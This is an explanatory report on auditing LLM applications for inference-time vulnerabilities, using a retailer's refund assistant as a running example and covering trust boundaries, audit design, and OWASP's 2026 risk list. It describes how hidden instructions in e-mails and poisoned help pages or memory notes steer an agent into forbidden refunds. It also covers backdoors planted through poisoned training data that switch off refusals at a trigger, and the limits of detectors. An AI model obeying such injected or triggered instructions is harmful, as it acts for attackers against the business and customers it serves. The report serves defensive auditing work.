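# Auditing LLM Applications for Inference-Time Vulnerabilities, from Development to Operation

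## What an LLM application is and what an audit of it examines

An LLM application is a product built on a large language model (LLM), and auditing it for inference-time vulnerabilities means looking for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit while it runs. An LLM produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce an output, which doesn't change the weights. An attacker at inference time therefore works through the text that reaches the model, the tools it can call and the software that serves it. Corrupting the training data instead creates a training-time vulnerability, which is in the weights and requires different checks.

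The model is only one part of an LLM application. The software company Red Hat advises security analysts to concentrate on the whole system, because a model on its own only takes in bytes through one input layer and returns other bytes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators in the system. It points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent, an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools, if that agent can write to a database.

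### One request through a retailer's assistant

An online retailer, for example, might have an assistant that answers customers' emails. It searches help pages, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $100 without staff approval. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $40 back. Before she gets a reply, her request crosses six trust boundaries, which are points where data or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

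1. The e-mail arrives. Anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the retailer controls neither the wording nor the attachments. The first boundary runs between the public and the application.
2. Ordinary program code builds the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here cover tone and the returns policy. It then searches the retrieval store, adds two help pages on damaged goods, and adds the e-mail. The second boundary lies between the store and the input, because whoever can edit a help page can put text in front of the model.
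3. The code sends the whole input to the model, which in this case runs on another company's servers. At this third boundary customer data leaves the retailer, and the retailer comes to depend on serving software that it does not control.
4. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the order-lookup function and an order number. The application's code parses it and runs the query. This is the fourth boundary, where text turns into action, and Red Hat's advice applies to it directly: treat model output as untrusted until something has validated it.
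5. The order record comes back and the code adds it to the model's input. The record includes a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout, so the retailer's own database can carry an outsider's words across this fifth boundary.
6. The model outputs a second tool call, for a $40 refund, which crosses the fourth boundary again. The refund service pays. The model then writes a reply and the code e-mails it to the customer. At the sixth boundary, anything that was in the model's input can leave the company, including another customer's order if the lookup went wrong.

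In October 2025, Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, a quick test for designs of this kind. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reports that under this rule an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The retailer's assistant has all three, so under the rule it should not act without human approval or another reliable check. Willison, a developer who has worked as a security engineer, liked the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta then changed its label for the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

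### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the system prompt, the help pages, the order record and the e-mail as a single sequence of tokens. Developers naturally think of this input as two parts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the usual format as a trusted instruction and untrusted data from outside, separated by delimiters whose form varies from model to model. These delimiters only mark the text, and the model still computes the next token from the whole sequence.

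Database engineers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. They solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the data separate from the command so that the database engine never executes the data. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix isn't available for LLMs, because the model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish data from instructions. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. The NCSC had already warned in 2023, in *Exercise caution building off LLMs*, that the weakness might be inherent in the technology.

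Model providers label the source of each piece of text with role tags (system, user, tool output and so on) that are supposed to carry different amounts of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of a text's role follows these tags. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, where style affected its scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

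That conversation ran on one model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. The measure also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but in a separate experiment, rewording attack texts to remove their imitated style while keeping their argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the style helps cause the attacks to succeed.

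Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint, give a formal argument that it cannot. Part of the argument concerns an ideal detector that has to tell, from the model's internal representation of a text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both kinds of source are equally likely, the lowest error the detector can reach is

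P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.9 leaves an error of 5%, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since words like "the" and "you" occur in instructions and data alike and map to the same vectors. For the later layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than prove one, and a critic would start there.

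The result also does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover designs in which something outside the model makes the decision. If the refund service enforces the $100 limit in its own code, no e-mail can produce a $5,000 refund, whatever the model outputs. The model still decides whether a customer deserves a $90 refund, so the argument applies to that decision.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

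Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a non-returnable item. She writes a complaint and adds a paragraph that imitates the retailer's policy notices and announces an exception for her order. The paragraph is in white type on a white background, so staff would notice only the complaint. If the model issues the refund, the injection has worked. It is indirect because the text arrived in content that the application reads. A help page or a delivery note could also have contained it.

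The victim may also be the assistant's own user. In a 2023 talk, Willison gave the example of a personal email assistant that receives a stranger's instructions to forward its user's password-reset emails and then delete the traces.

A jailbreak makes a model break its own safety rules. For example, someone writes to the retailer's address, pretends to be writing a novel, and gets instructions for building a weapon. No money moves and no customer data leaks. In Willison's (2024) definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to get round the safety filters built into the model. The two can overlap in practice, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of injection or the goal of one. The distinction is still useful to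 an auditor because it suggests who can fix the fault. Fixing jailbreaks is largely up to the model's provider, while fixing injection is largely up to the retailer, which decided what its assistant reads and what it may do.

### What an audit consists of

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit as systematically and independently gathering and weighing evidence about a system or an organisation, and reporting the results to the people with a stake in them. The retailer therefore has to settle several things before anyone sends a test e-mail.

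The auditor has to specify the version of the assistant being audited, including its model release, system prompt, help pages and tool permissions, because the findings apply to that combination. The auditor also needs criteria. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with set rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for what could go wrong. A usable criterion for this assistant would be that no text from outside the company can cause a refund that the returns policy forbids. The evidence might be test transcripts, tool logs and the refund service's configuration, complete enough for a second examiner to check the finding.

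Auditors vary in how independent they are. An internal team knows the system but works for the people who want to launch it. External auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on the company for access. Mökander and colleagues conclude that LLMs need external audits, and that these work only if the company cooperates.

They use a scale of access that runs from public information, through the model itself, to everything the developer has, and they hold that the lower levels are typically enough for auditing an application. That looks too low for attack testing. An examiner who can only send e-mails will learn that a refund did not arrive, but not whether the model declined to issue it or the injection worked and the refund service blocked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes deep access to non-public information in its definition of an audit, because outside information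 may not reveal vulnerabilities below the surface. Its proposals cover companies that develop the most capable models and leave out firms that only build on them, though it notes that an audit of a firm in the second group is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. The retailer cannot arrange that, so its auditor should list the model's soundness among the assumptions.

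Three neighbouring activities supply evidence to an audit without amounting to one:

- Red teaming tests a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A red team that obtains a forbidden refund has a finding, but it need not have worked from agreed criteria or checked the boundaries it did not attack.
- Benchmarking puts a standard set of questions to a model and scores the answers. Red Hat calls this the most common way to measure a model's safety. It helps the retailer choose a model, but the benchmark contains no refund tool.
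- Monitoring watches the live system. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and looking into failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

Mökander and colleagues introduced the layered view of LLM audits. Governance audits examine the organisation that builds and distributes a model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release. Application audits examine the products built on the model and check the limits that the model audit found. The retailer's assistant needs an application audit because its e-mails, help pages and refund tool exist only at that layer. But Mökander and colleagues describe application audits as assessing whether a product's purpose is lawful and how its outputs affect people, and they treat adversarial attacks as a matter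 of model robustness. A refund triggered by an injected instruction does not fit that division well, because it depends on the tool's permissions as much as on the model.

### Development, deployment and operation

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of an LLM system into eight stages. The retailer buys the results of the first four (data collection, pretraining, alignment, and packaging with its supply chain) and is responsible for the other four: retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool execution, and deployment with maintenance. The retailer needs only three stages to plan its audits.

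| Stage | What exists by then | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Development, from design to a candidate version | Design documents, draft system prompt, tool definitions, a test copy with invented orders | Where the trust boundaries lie; which tools the model can call after reading a stranger's e-mail; whether attacks on the test copy produce refunds |
| Deployment, the release into real use | Live credentials and permissions, the full retrieval store, filter settings, the chosen model version | Whether the live set-up matches the tested one; who can edit help pages; whether the refund service itself enforces the limit |
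| Operation, from release to retirement | Logs, complaints, incident reports, records of changes | Clusters of failed tool calls; changes since the last audit; whether a fixed fault has returned |

Some faults are easiest to remove at the design stage. David C relays a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the retailer's model could look up only a customer's own orders while her e-mail is in its input. An auditor can check this during development from the tool definitions alone.

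Other faults arise only after release. The retailer may add help pages every week, and its provider may replace the model, so that the audited version is no longer in service. Mökander and colleagues distinguish snapshot audits, which happen once or at intervals, from continuous ones, and argue that auditing LLMs needs to be partly continuous after release.

### Attack success rate

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tester sets 20 tasks for the retailer's assistant, each involving a forbidden refund on a different order, and attempts each task 10 times. The model outputs the refund call in 12 of the 200 attempts, and those 12 fall on 6 of the tasks. The attack success rate is 6% per attempt and 30% per task.

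The success rate also depends on what counts as reaching the goal. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* counts an attack as successful when the model responds to the injected instruction. In one of their agent tests, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. If the refund service rejects 4 of the 12 calls because they exceed the limit, the retailer's rate per attempt is 4% by the stricter standard, which counts only completed actions.

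A low attack success rate can mislead when the attacker can try again. Willison says that "99% is a failing grade" for attack filters in application security, because attackers keep trying until they find the 1% that gets through. If each e-mail independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden refund.

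## Poisoned training data and injected instructions compared

The retailer's assistant can also inherit a weakness from the text that another company used to train the underlying model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes with about 250 documents, suggesting that such an attack may need little text. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

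### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually measured poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data, as a percentage of that data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes an impractical number of documents for an attacker to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

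The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

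Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this goal because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, whereas a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers often can't be measured until after further training.

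To measure the effect, the researchers gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size finished with a rise of more than 200.

A set of 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each contains 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens would have to plant about 155,000 such documents.

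Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They also used fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned versions did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a buyer could not detect the backdoor by comparing benchmark scores.

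The experiment has important limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. The team did not test whether a backdoor survives the safety training that developers apply after pretraining, and it calls earlier findings on this inconclusive. When the team kept training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, and the speed varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

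The team also put the documents into its own training data. As The Decoder points out, a real attacker first has to get material into a developer's training set. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Publishers can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic hash of the original data, a short code that lets downloaders check that nothing has changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a model, but much weaker evidence that anyone could get a backdoor into a finished commercial product.

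### A backdoor and a hidden instruction side by side

An attacker who wants the retailer's assistant to grant a forbidden refund could hide an instruction in an e-mail today. To do the same by poisoning training data, the attacker could publish web pages that teach a future model to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, wait for a developer to train on the pages and for the retailer to adopt the model, and then e-mail the phrase. Teaching a model to do this is far more elaborate than anything in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour takes more documents.

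| | Backdoor from poisoned training documents | Instruction hidden in an e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training, and again to send the trigger | While the assistant is in service |
| Access needed | A way to get documents into the developer's training data | The retailer's e-mail address |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as those weights are in use, unless later training removes it | One request, unless the application stores the text |
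| Where traces remain | In the training data and, in a form that nobody can simply read, in the weights; the trigger may be in the retailer's logs | In the mailbox, the logged model input and the tool logs |
| Who can repair it | Whoever trains the model | The retailer |
| Which test would find it | A search of the training data, or a search for triggers and for signs of them inside the model | Test e-mails with hidden instructions, checked against the refund log |

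The backdoor takes more work, but one poisoned model may affect thousands of applications. It is also much harder to test for. A tester looking for injection knows where to put the text and can read the outcome from the refund log, but a tester looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. A close guess doesn't help much. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models nearly always kept refusing when the prompt contained a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, as a clean model would.

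An investigator can recover the e-mail that carried the injected instructions and replay it. Poisoned documents are in a training corpus that the developer may not share, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding them in a large corpus may be very difficult even for people who have access to it.

### What the application's owner can repair

The retailer sends text to its provider's servers and gets text back. It can't inspect the model's weights and has never seen the training data. If it downloaded an open model instead, it would have the weights but still no reliable way to find a backdoor in them. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary vulnerability scanning catches some faults in model files, but that backdoors call for new methods, such as trying to identify the features inside a model that respond to a trigger. Removing a backdoor would require more training, which costs money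 and takes expertise that a retailer is unlikely to have.

It does control the system prompt, the help pages, what the code adds to the model's input, and what the tools will do. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026), a preprint written from the viewpoint of a company that serves models, lists the defences available at each stage. It lists "none" for poisoned data and backdoored weights, because both are fixed once the model is running. The defences it lists for live requests and user sessions include input and output filters and detection of suspicious behaviour.

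"None" is right about the weights, but the consequences can still be limited. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and to design the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little damage. The $100 limit in the refund service's own code does this, and it works as well against a backdoor as against an injected instruction. The retailer could also change models, though another developer may have trained on the same web pages.

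### NIST's division by stage

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2, makes the stage of attack a major dividing line for generative AI. Training-time attacks target pretraining or fine-tuning. Inference-time attacks target a model that is already deployed, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of them to four common practices:

- placing instructions in the model's input, ahead of the user's text;
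- fetching outside content while the application runs;
- passing the model's output straight to a web page or a command;
- letting an agent act on its output and feed the results back in.

The retailer's assistant does all four. Behind many of the resulting weaknesses is the single stream of instructions and data.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can carry out data poisoning. One who controls the model itself, through open weights or a public fine-tuning service, can carry out model poisoning, which means offering others a model with a fault already in it. Indirect prompt injection requires control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will read at run time. Query access, the ability to send the model input, is enough for direct attacks. An auditor can ask who outside the company has each of these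 four.

Wang and Luan (2026) group threats differently in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sorting them by how data and models affect each other. They put poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in one class because in all three an attacker uses data to make a model misbehave. This grouping helps show how one attack can aid another. For example, they cite evidence that poisoning can make it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The grouping is less useful for an audit because it combines a fault that only retraining can remove with one that an input filter might stop.

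### Cases that cross the division

Some attacks involve both training and inference, or have lasting effects. Asking what someone would have to change to stop such an attack can help classify it. If replacing the model with an unpoisoned copy would stop it, the weakness is in the weights and counts as a training-time vulnerability. It is an inference-time vulnerability if the attack would continue until someone cleaned a document store or withdrew a permission.

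A backdoor causes harm at inference, and its trigger may arrive in an ordinary e-mail. But the vulnerability comes from training, because the trigger would have no effect on an unpoisoned copy of the model. The person who sends the trigger need not be the one who planted the backdoor. In the retailer's case, an auditor would record both a possible flaw that only the provider can remove and the retailer's own decision to let strangers' text reach a model that can move money.

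Despite its name, a poisoned retrieval store belongs with injected instructions. Suppose a contractor with editing rights adds a false returns policy to a retailer's help pages. A model trained on clean data would read the same page and could repeat the false policy. Like a backdoor, the false policy persists, and it affects every customer whose question brings up that page, but the retailer can end the attack by deleting the false text.

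A model that resists other attacks may still be vulnerable to poisoned stores and memory. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) tested five models against 40 kinds of attack. Attacks on the most resistant model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded in 18.3% of valid runs overall, but those through poisoned stores and memory succeeded at an average rate of 37.5%. The comparison is rough because each kind of attack had its own definition of success.

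An application with persistent memory may itself store the poison. If the retailer lets its assistant keep notes on each customer, an e-mail in March could get it to note that the sender is exempt from the returns policy, and a plain refund request in June could bring the note back. Nothing in the June e-mail would look suspicious, so an investigator would need a log of when each note appeared and which message led to it. To check for this vulnerability, an auditor could adapt the test conditions that Guo and colleagues set out for stored records by planting a record, looking for its effect in a fresh session, then deleting the record and trying again. Like the false help page, the note would mislead an unpoisoned model too, so this is an inference-time vulnerability.

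An application's owner takes part in training when it fine-tunes the model. If the retailer fine-tunes its model on 10,000 old e-mails, it creates new weights that the provider's safety tests didn't cover. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023, cited by Souly and colleagues) reports that safeguards can also be lost unintentionally. Although this weakness is in the weights, the retailer can repair it by going back to the provider's version. It can also look for the damage before release by running the same harmful requests on the model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may not remove an inherited backdoor, because researchers have found backdoors that persisted through it.

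User feedback is the hardest to classify, because the attacker works through the live application but the weakness ends up in the model's weights. Suppose a retailer lets customers rate its assistant's replies and passes the ratings to whoever trains the next version. A group of customers could praise every reply that bends the refund rules. Vassilev and colleagues note that training on human feedback may involve many people, and that poisoned feedback can teach a model a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. The retailer can delete the ratings before the next round of training, but deleting them afterwards doesn't change the model. An auditor therefore has to find out where ratings and logs go, especially since a logged e-mail with an injected instruction could also end up in the training data.

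### MechAudit-40: one detector for both kinds

If training-time and inference-time weaknesses disturb a model in similar ways, one detector might catch both. Guo and colleagues tested this idea in September 2026 with 40 published attack mechanisms, five in each of eight categories. Five categories cover attacks through a user's own messages, from automatically optimised character strings to slow persuasion over many turns. The other three cover instructions injected through outside content or tools, poisoned retrieval stores and memory, and backdoors in the weights. The backdoors are the 5 training-time mechanisms, and the other 35 act at inference time.

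They ran every mechanism on five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 3 to 20 billion parameters. For each combination of mechanism and model, they matched 500 attacked runs, including those where the attack failed, with clean runs of the same tasks. This gave them 100,000 pairs of runs for learning how an attack changes a model's internal activations.

Their detector, MechAudit, reads these activations at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything, and it needs only the one run. It compares each measured feature with a bank of benign runs on the same model:

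z = (f − c) / s

where f is the feature's value in this run, c is its median over the benign runs, and s is the distance between their 10th and 90th percentiles. If the median is 2.0 and that distance is 0.5, a run with a value of 3.5 scores 3. The scores then go through two checks. One is a classifier trained on known attacks, and the other measures how far the whole set of scores lies from the benign runs, whatever the cause. If either exceeds its threshold, the detector raises an alert. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds on benign inputs that resemble attacks, such as encoded text and ordinary discussions of security.

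Guo and colleagues then held some attacks out of training to test whether the detector would recognise new ones. It flagged 81.1% of attack runs and 0.70% of benign runs when one mechanism was held out at a time, and 78.1% and 0.66% when a whole category was held out. The small drop suggests that quite different attacks have something in common inside the model. However, the detector needs benign runs from the model it monitors to calibrate its threshold. When they held out a category and also applied the threshold to a model they had not calibrated it for, the detector caught only 5.0% of attacks.

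Backdoors were harder to detect than inference-time attacks. The detector was tested with one mechanism held out at a time. Across the five mechanisms in each category, it caught an average of 89.7% of runs with poisoned stores or memory, 86.8% of those with injected instructions and 64.5% of those with backdoors. Backdoor detection varied widely. One backdoor succeeded in 87% of valid runs on the model Qwen3-4B, and the detector missed every test run that contained it. On Llama-3.2-3B, the detector caught the same backdoor 99.1% of the time.

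Much simpler methods did better on average. A classifier that used only the wording of the input, not the model's activations, caught 92.7% of held-out attacks with about the same rate of false alarms. But it caught none of the runs for its worst mechanism, whereas MechAudit's worst average was 50.4%. Guo and colleagues argue that worst-case performance matters more than the average because attackers will choose a method that the detector misses. That is a fair point, but they tested only attackers who do not adapt to the detector, and one who did might reduce MechAudit's worst-case detection rate well below 50%.

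One method can detect both kinds of weakness to some extent, but only while an attack is under way. It cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger nobody has sent, and Guo and colleagues say that an absence of alerts does not show that the weights are free of backdoors. An alert also does not mean that the attack worked. When they tried to predict success from the same internal signals, their predictions were barely better than chance.

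In practice, the retailer would need access to the model's activations, which its provider does not offer. Even on open models, Guo and colleagues had to collect the activations separately because vLLM, the serving software they used, does not expose them. Investigators would also have to sort real alerts from false ones. If the assistant received 10,000 harmless e-mails and 10 attacks in a day, at the measured rates it would raise about 70 false alerts and 8 true ones.

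They would also have to work out whom to call. In a separate analysis, Guo and colleagues tried to recover each mechanism's category from its effects on the models and their behaviour, but they placed three of the five backdoors in inference-time categories. To find the source of a true alert, someone has to repeat the run with the outside text removed, and then on weights known to be clean. The retailer can do the first test itself but depends on its provider for the second.

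## What an audit covers, according to OWASP's risk list and testing guides

The retailer's auditor can start with the risk list and testing guides of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) to decide which weaknesses to look for. OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that runs open-source projects on software security, and its guides are free. Its GenAI Security Project released the third edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

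OWASP's risk list names risks and suggests remedies, but an auditor can't use it as audit criteria. A heading such as "excessive agency" doesn't specify which test e-mail to send or what result counts as a failure. OWASP covers those details in separate testing guides.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Hundreds of practitioners vote on each edition, and until 2026 their judgement alone determined the ranking. For the new edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, cites Steve Wilson, the list's founder, as saying that automatic classifiers found 6,639 of the records detailed enough to sort. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. OWASP's press release mentions only "thousands" of incidents and gives no weights, but Invicti's *OWASP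 LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide that quotes the document at length, gives the same figures. The project's leaders, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), gave the vote more weight because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overrule practitioners.

The incident data did move some entries. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record put it near the top. If it came ninth in the vote and second in the record, for instance, a weighted average of the two ranks would be

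0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

which is close to the seventh place it took, up from ninth in 2025.

This calculation doesn't explain prompt injection's rank. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. If it placed eleventh on those counts, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would rank above it with an average of 2, if Invicti is right that the vote and the data both put disclosure second. OWASP must therefore have combined something finer than ranks, such as each category's share of the vote, or made an allowance for prompt injection. Either way, an auditor shouldn't give much weight to the difference between neighbouring ranks.

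### The ten categories

The table lists the risks in the order used by SC Media, which wrote its summary in partnership with OWASP. The last column gives the stage at which each weakness arises, which is training if sound weights would remove it and inference otherwise.

| 2026 | Category | 2025 | What goes wrong | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text, or an instruction hidden in an image or audio file, makes the model depart from what the developer intended | Inference |
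| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data leaves through a channel that should not carry it | Both |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires | Inference |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software component from a third party is faulty, or someone has tampered with it | Both |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the training data or the weights, including through fine-tuning | Training |
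| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up computing power or money without limit | Inference |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on output that is wrong but credible | Both |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The system prompt, tool definitions or internal policy text reach an outsider | Inference |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in the index of a retrieval store let outsiders influence or infer its contents | Inference |
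| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it | Inference |

The embeddings in the ninth category are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, and a retrieval store compares them to find relevant text. The three categories marked "both" need separate checks for each stage. Customer data can leak from an order record in the model's input, which the retailer controls, or from text the model memorised in training, which the retailer doesn't control. A supply-chain fault may be in downloaded weights or in the code around them. Misinformation may come from biased training data or an ambiguous prompt, and often involves no attacker.

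A risk can fall in OWASP's ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the category to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, which can leak data. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to other risks on the list being more urgent. Excessive agency rose because voters identified agents as the place where damage happens, and incidents supported that view. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, disagrees with that ranking and argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults.

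DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP also arranges the categories in three rings. The outer ring contains the points of entry, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, which are excessive agency, hidden context, retrieval faults and poor output handling. The impacts are at the centre, and they are disclosure, consumption and misinformation. A forbidden refund from the retailer is none of these three, so an auditor working inwards through the rings would have to add stolen money as another impact.

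The list is also meant for a model used as a component of an application. For a model that has tools and keeps memory between sessions, the project's leaders refer readers to a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP first published in December 2025. The retailer's assistant calls tools, so its auditor needs both lists.

An audit report should name the edition of OWASP's list as well as the category, because LLM07 is system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and misinformation in the 2026 edition. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that on 5 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, two days after the date on the 2026 edition.

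### Why prompt injection ranks first

OWASP attributes the shortage of recorded injections to a "defense effect". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

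That could be true, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting injection or if their attempts seldom did harm. In that case, practitioners would be overrating the threat. Patel points out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, whereas the incidents measure what has caused harm, and voters evidently misjudged misinformation. Some contributors to the list also work for companies that sell defences against injection. OWASP treats the two mismatches differently, since it accepts the high count for misinformation but offers a reason to discount the low one for injection.

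Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes the defence effect harder to believe. If he is right, something other than the models' resistance must be keeping the count down, perhaps filters and tight permissions, or a lack of interest among criminals.

The incident data have weaknesses too. A company that fixes an injection flaw in its own online service may never file a public record. An attack that begins with an injected instruction and ends with leaked customer data could easily be recorded as a data leak, particularly if the victim never learns how it started. A better measure would use logs from many companies to count injection attempts per thousand messages, how many the defences stop, and how many succeed.

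Laboratory attacks, such as those by Ye and colleagues, show that the weakness is real, but not how often anyone exploits it for gain. The evidence therefore supports treating injection as a widespread weakness but leaves open whether it causes the most harm. The retailer's auditor can plan without settling this, because anyone can e-mail the assistant and a successful injection pays the attacker directly. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, advises testers to assume that attackers already know the published attacks, and not to dismiss a severe outcome just because it is rare.

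### From the list to a test

Three OWASP guides help with testing. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide helps a team plan an attack exercise. OWASP suggests choosing threats based on what the application does, such as injection for a public chatbot or data leakage for an application that handles trade secrets. The guide also covers toxicity and bias, which are outside a security audit. The AI Testing Guide of November 2025 divides tests into application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The AI Exchange gives the most detailed procedures, including one for prompt injection that the retailer's auditor could follow almost as written.

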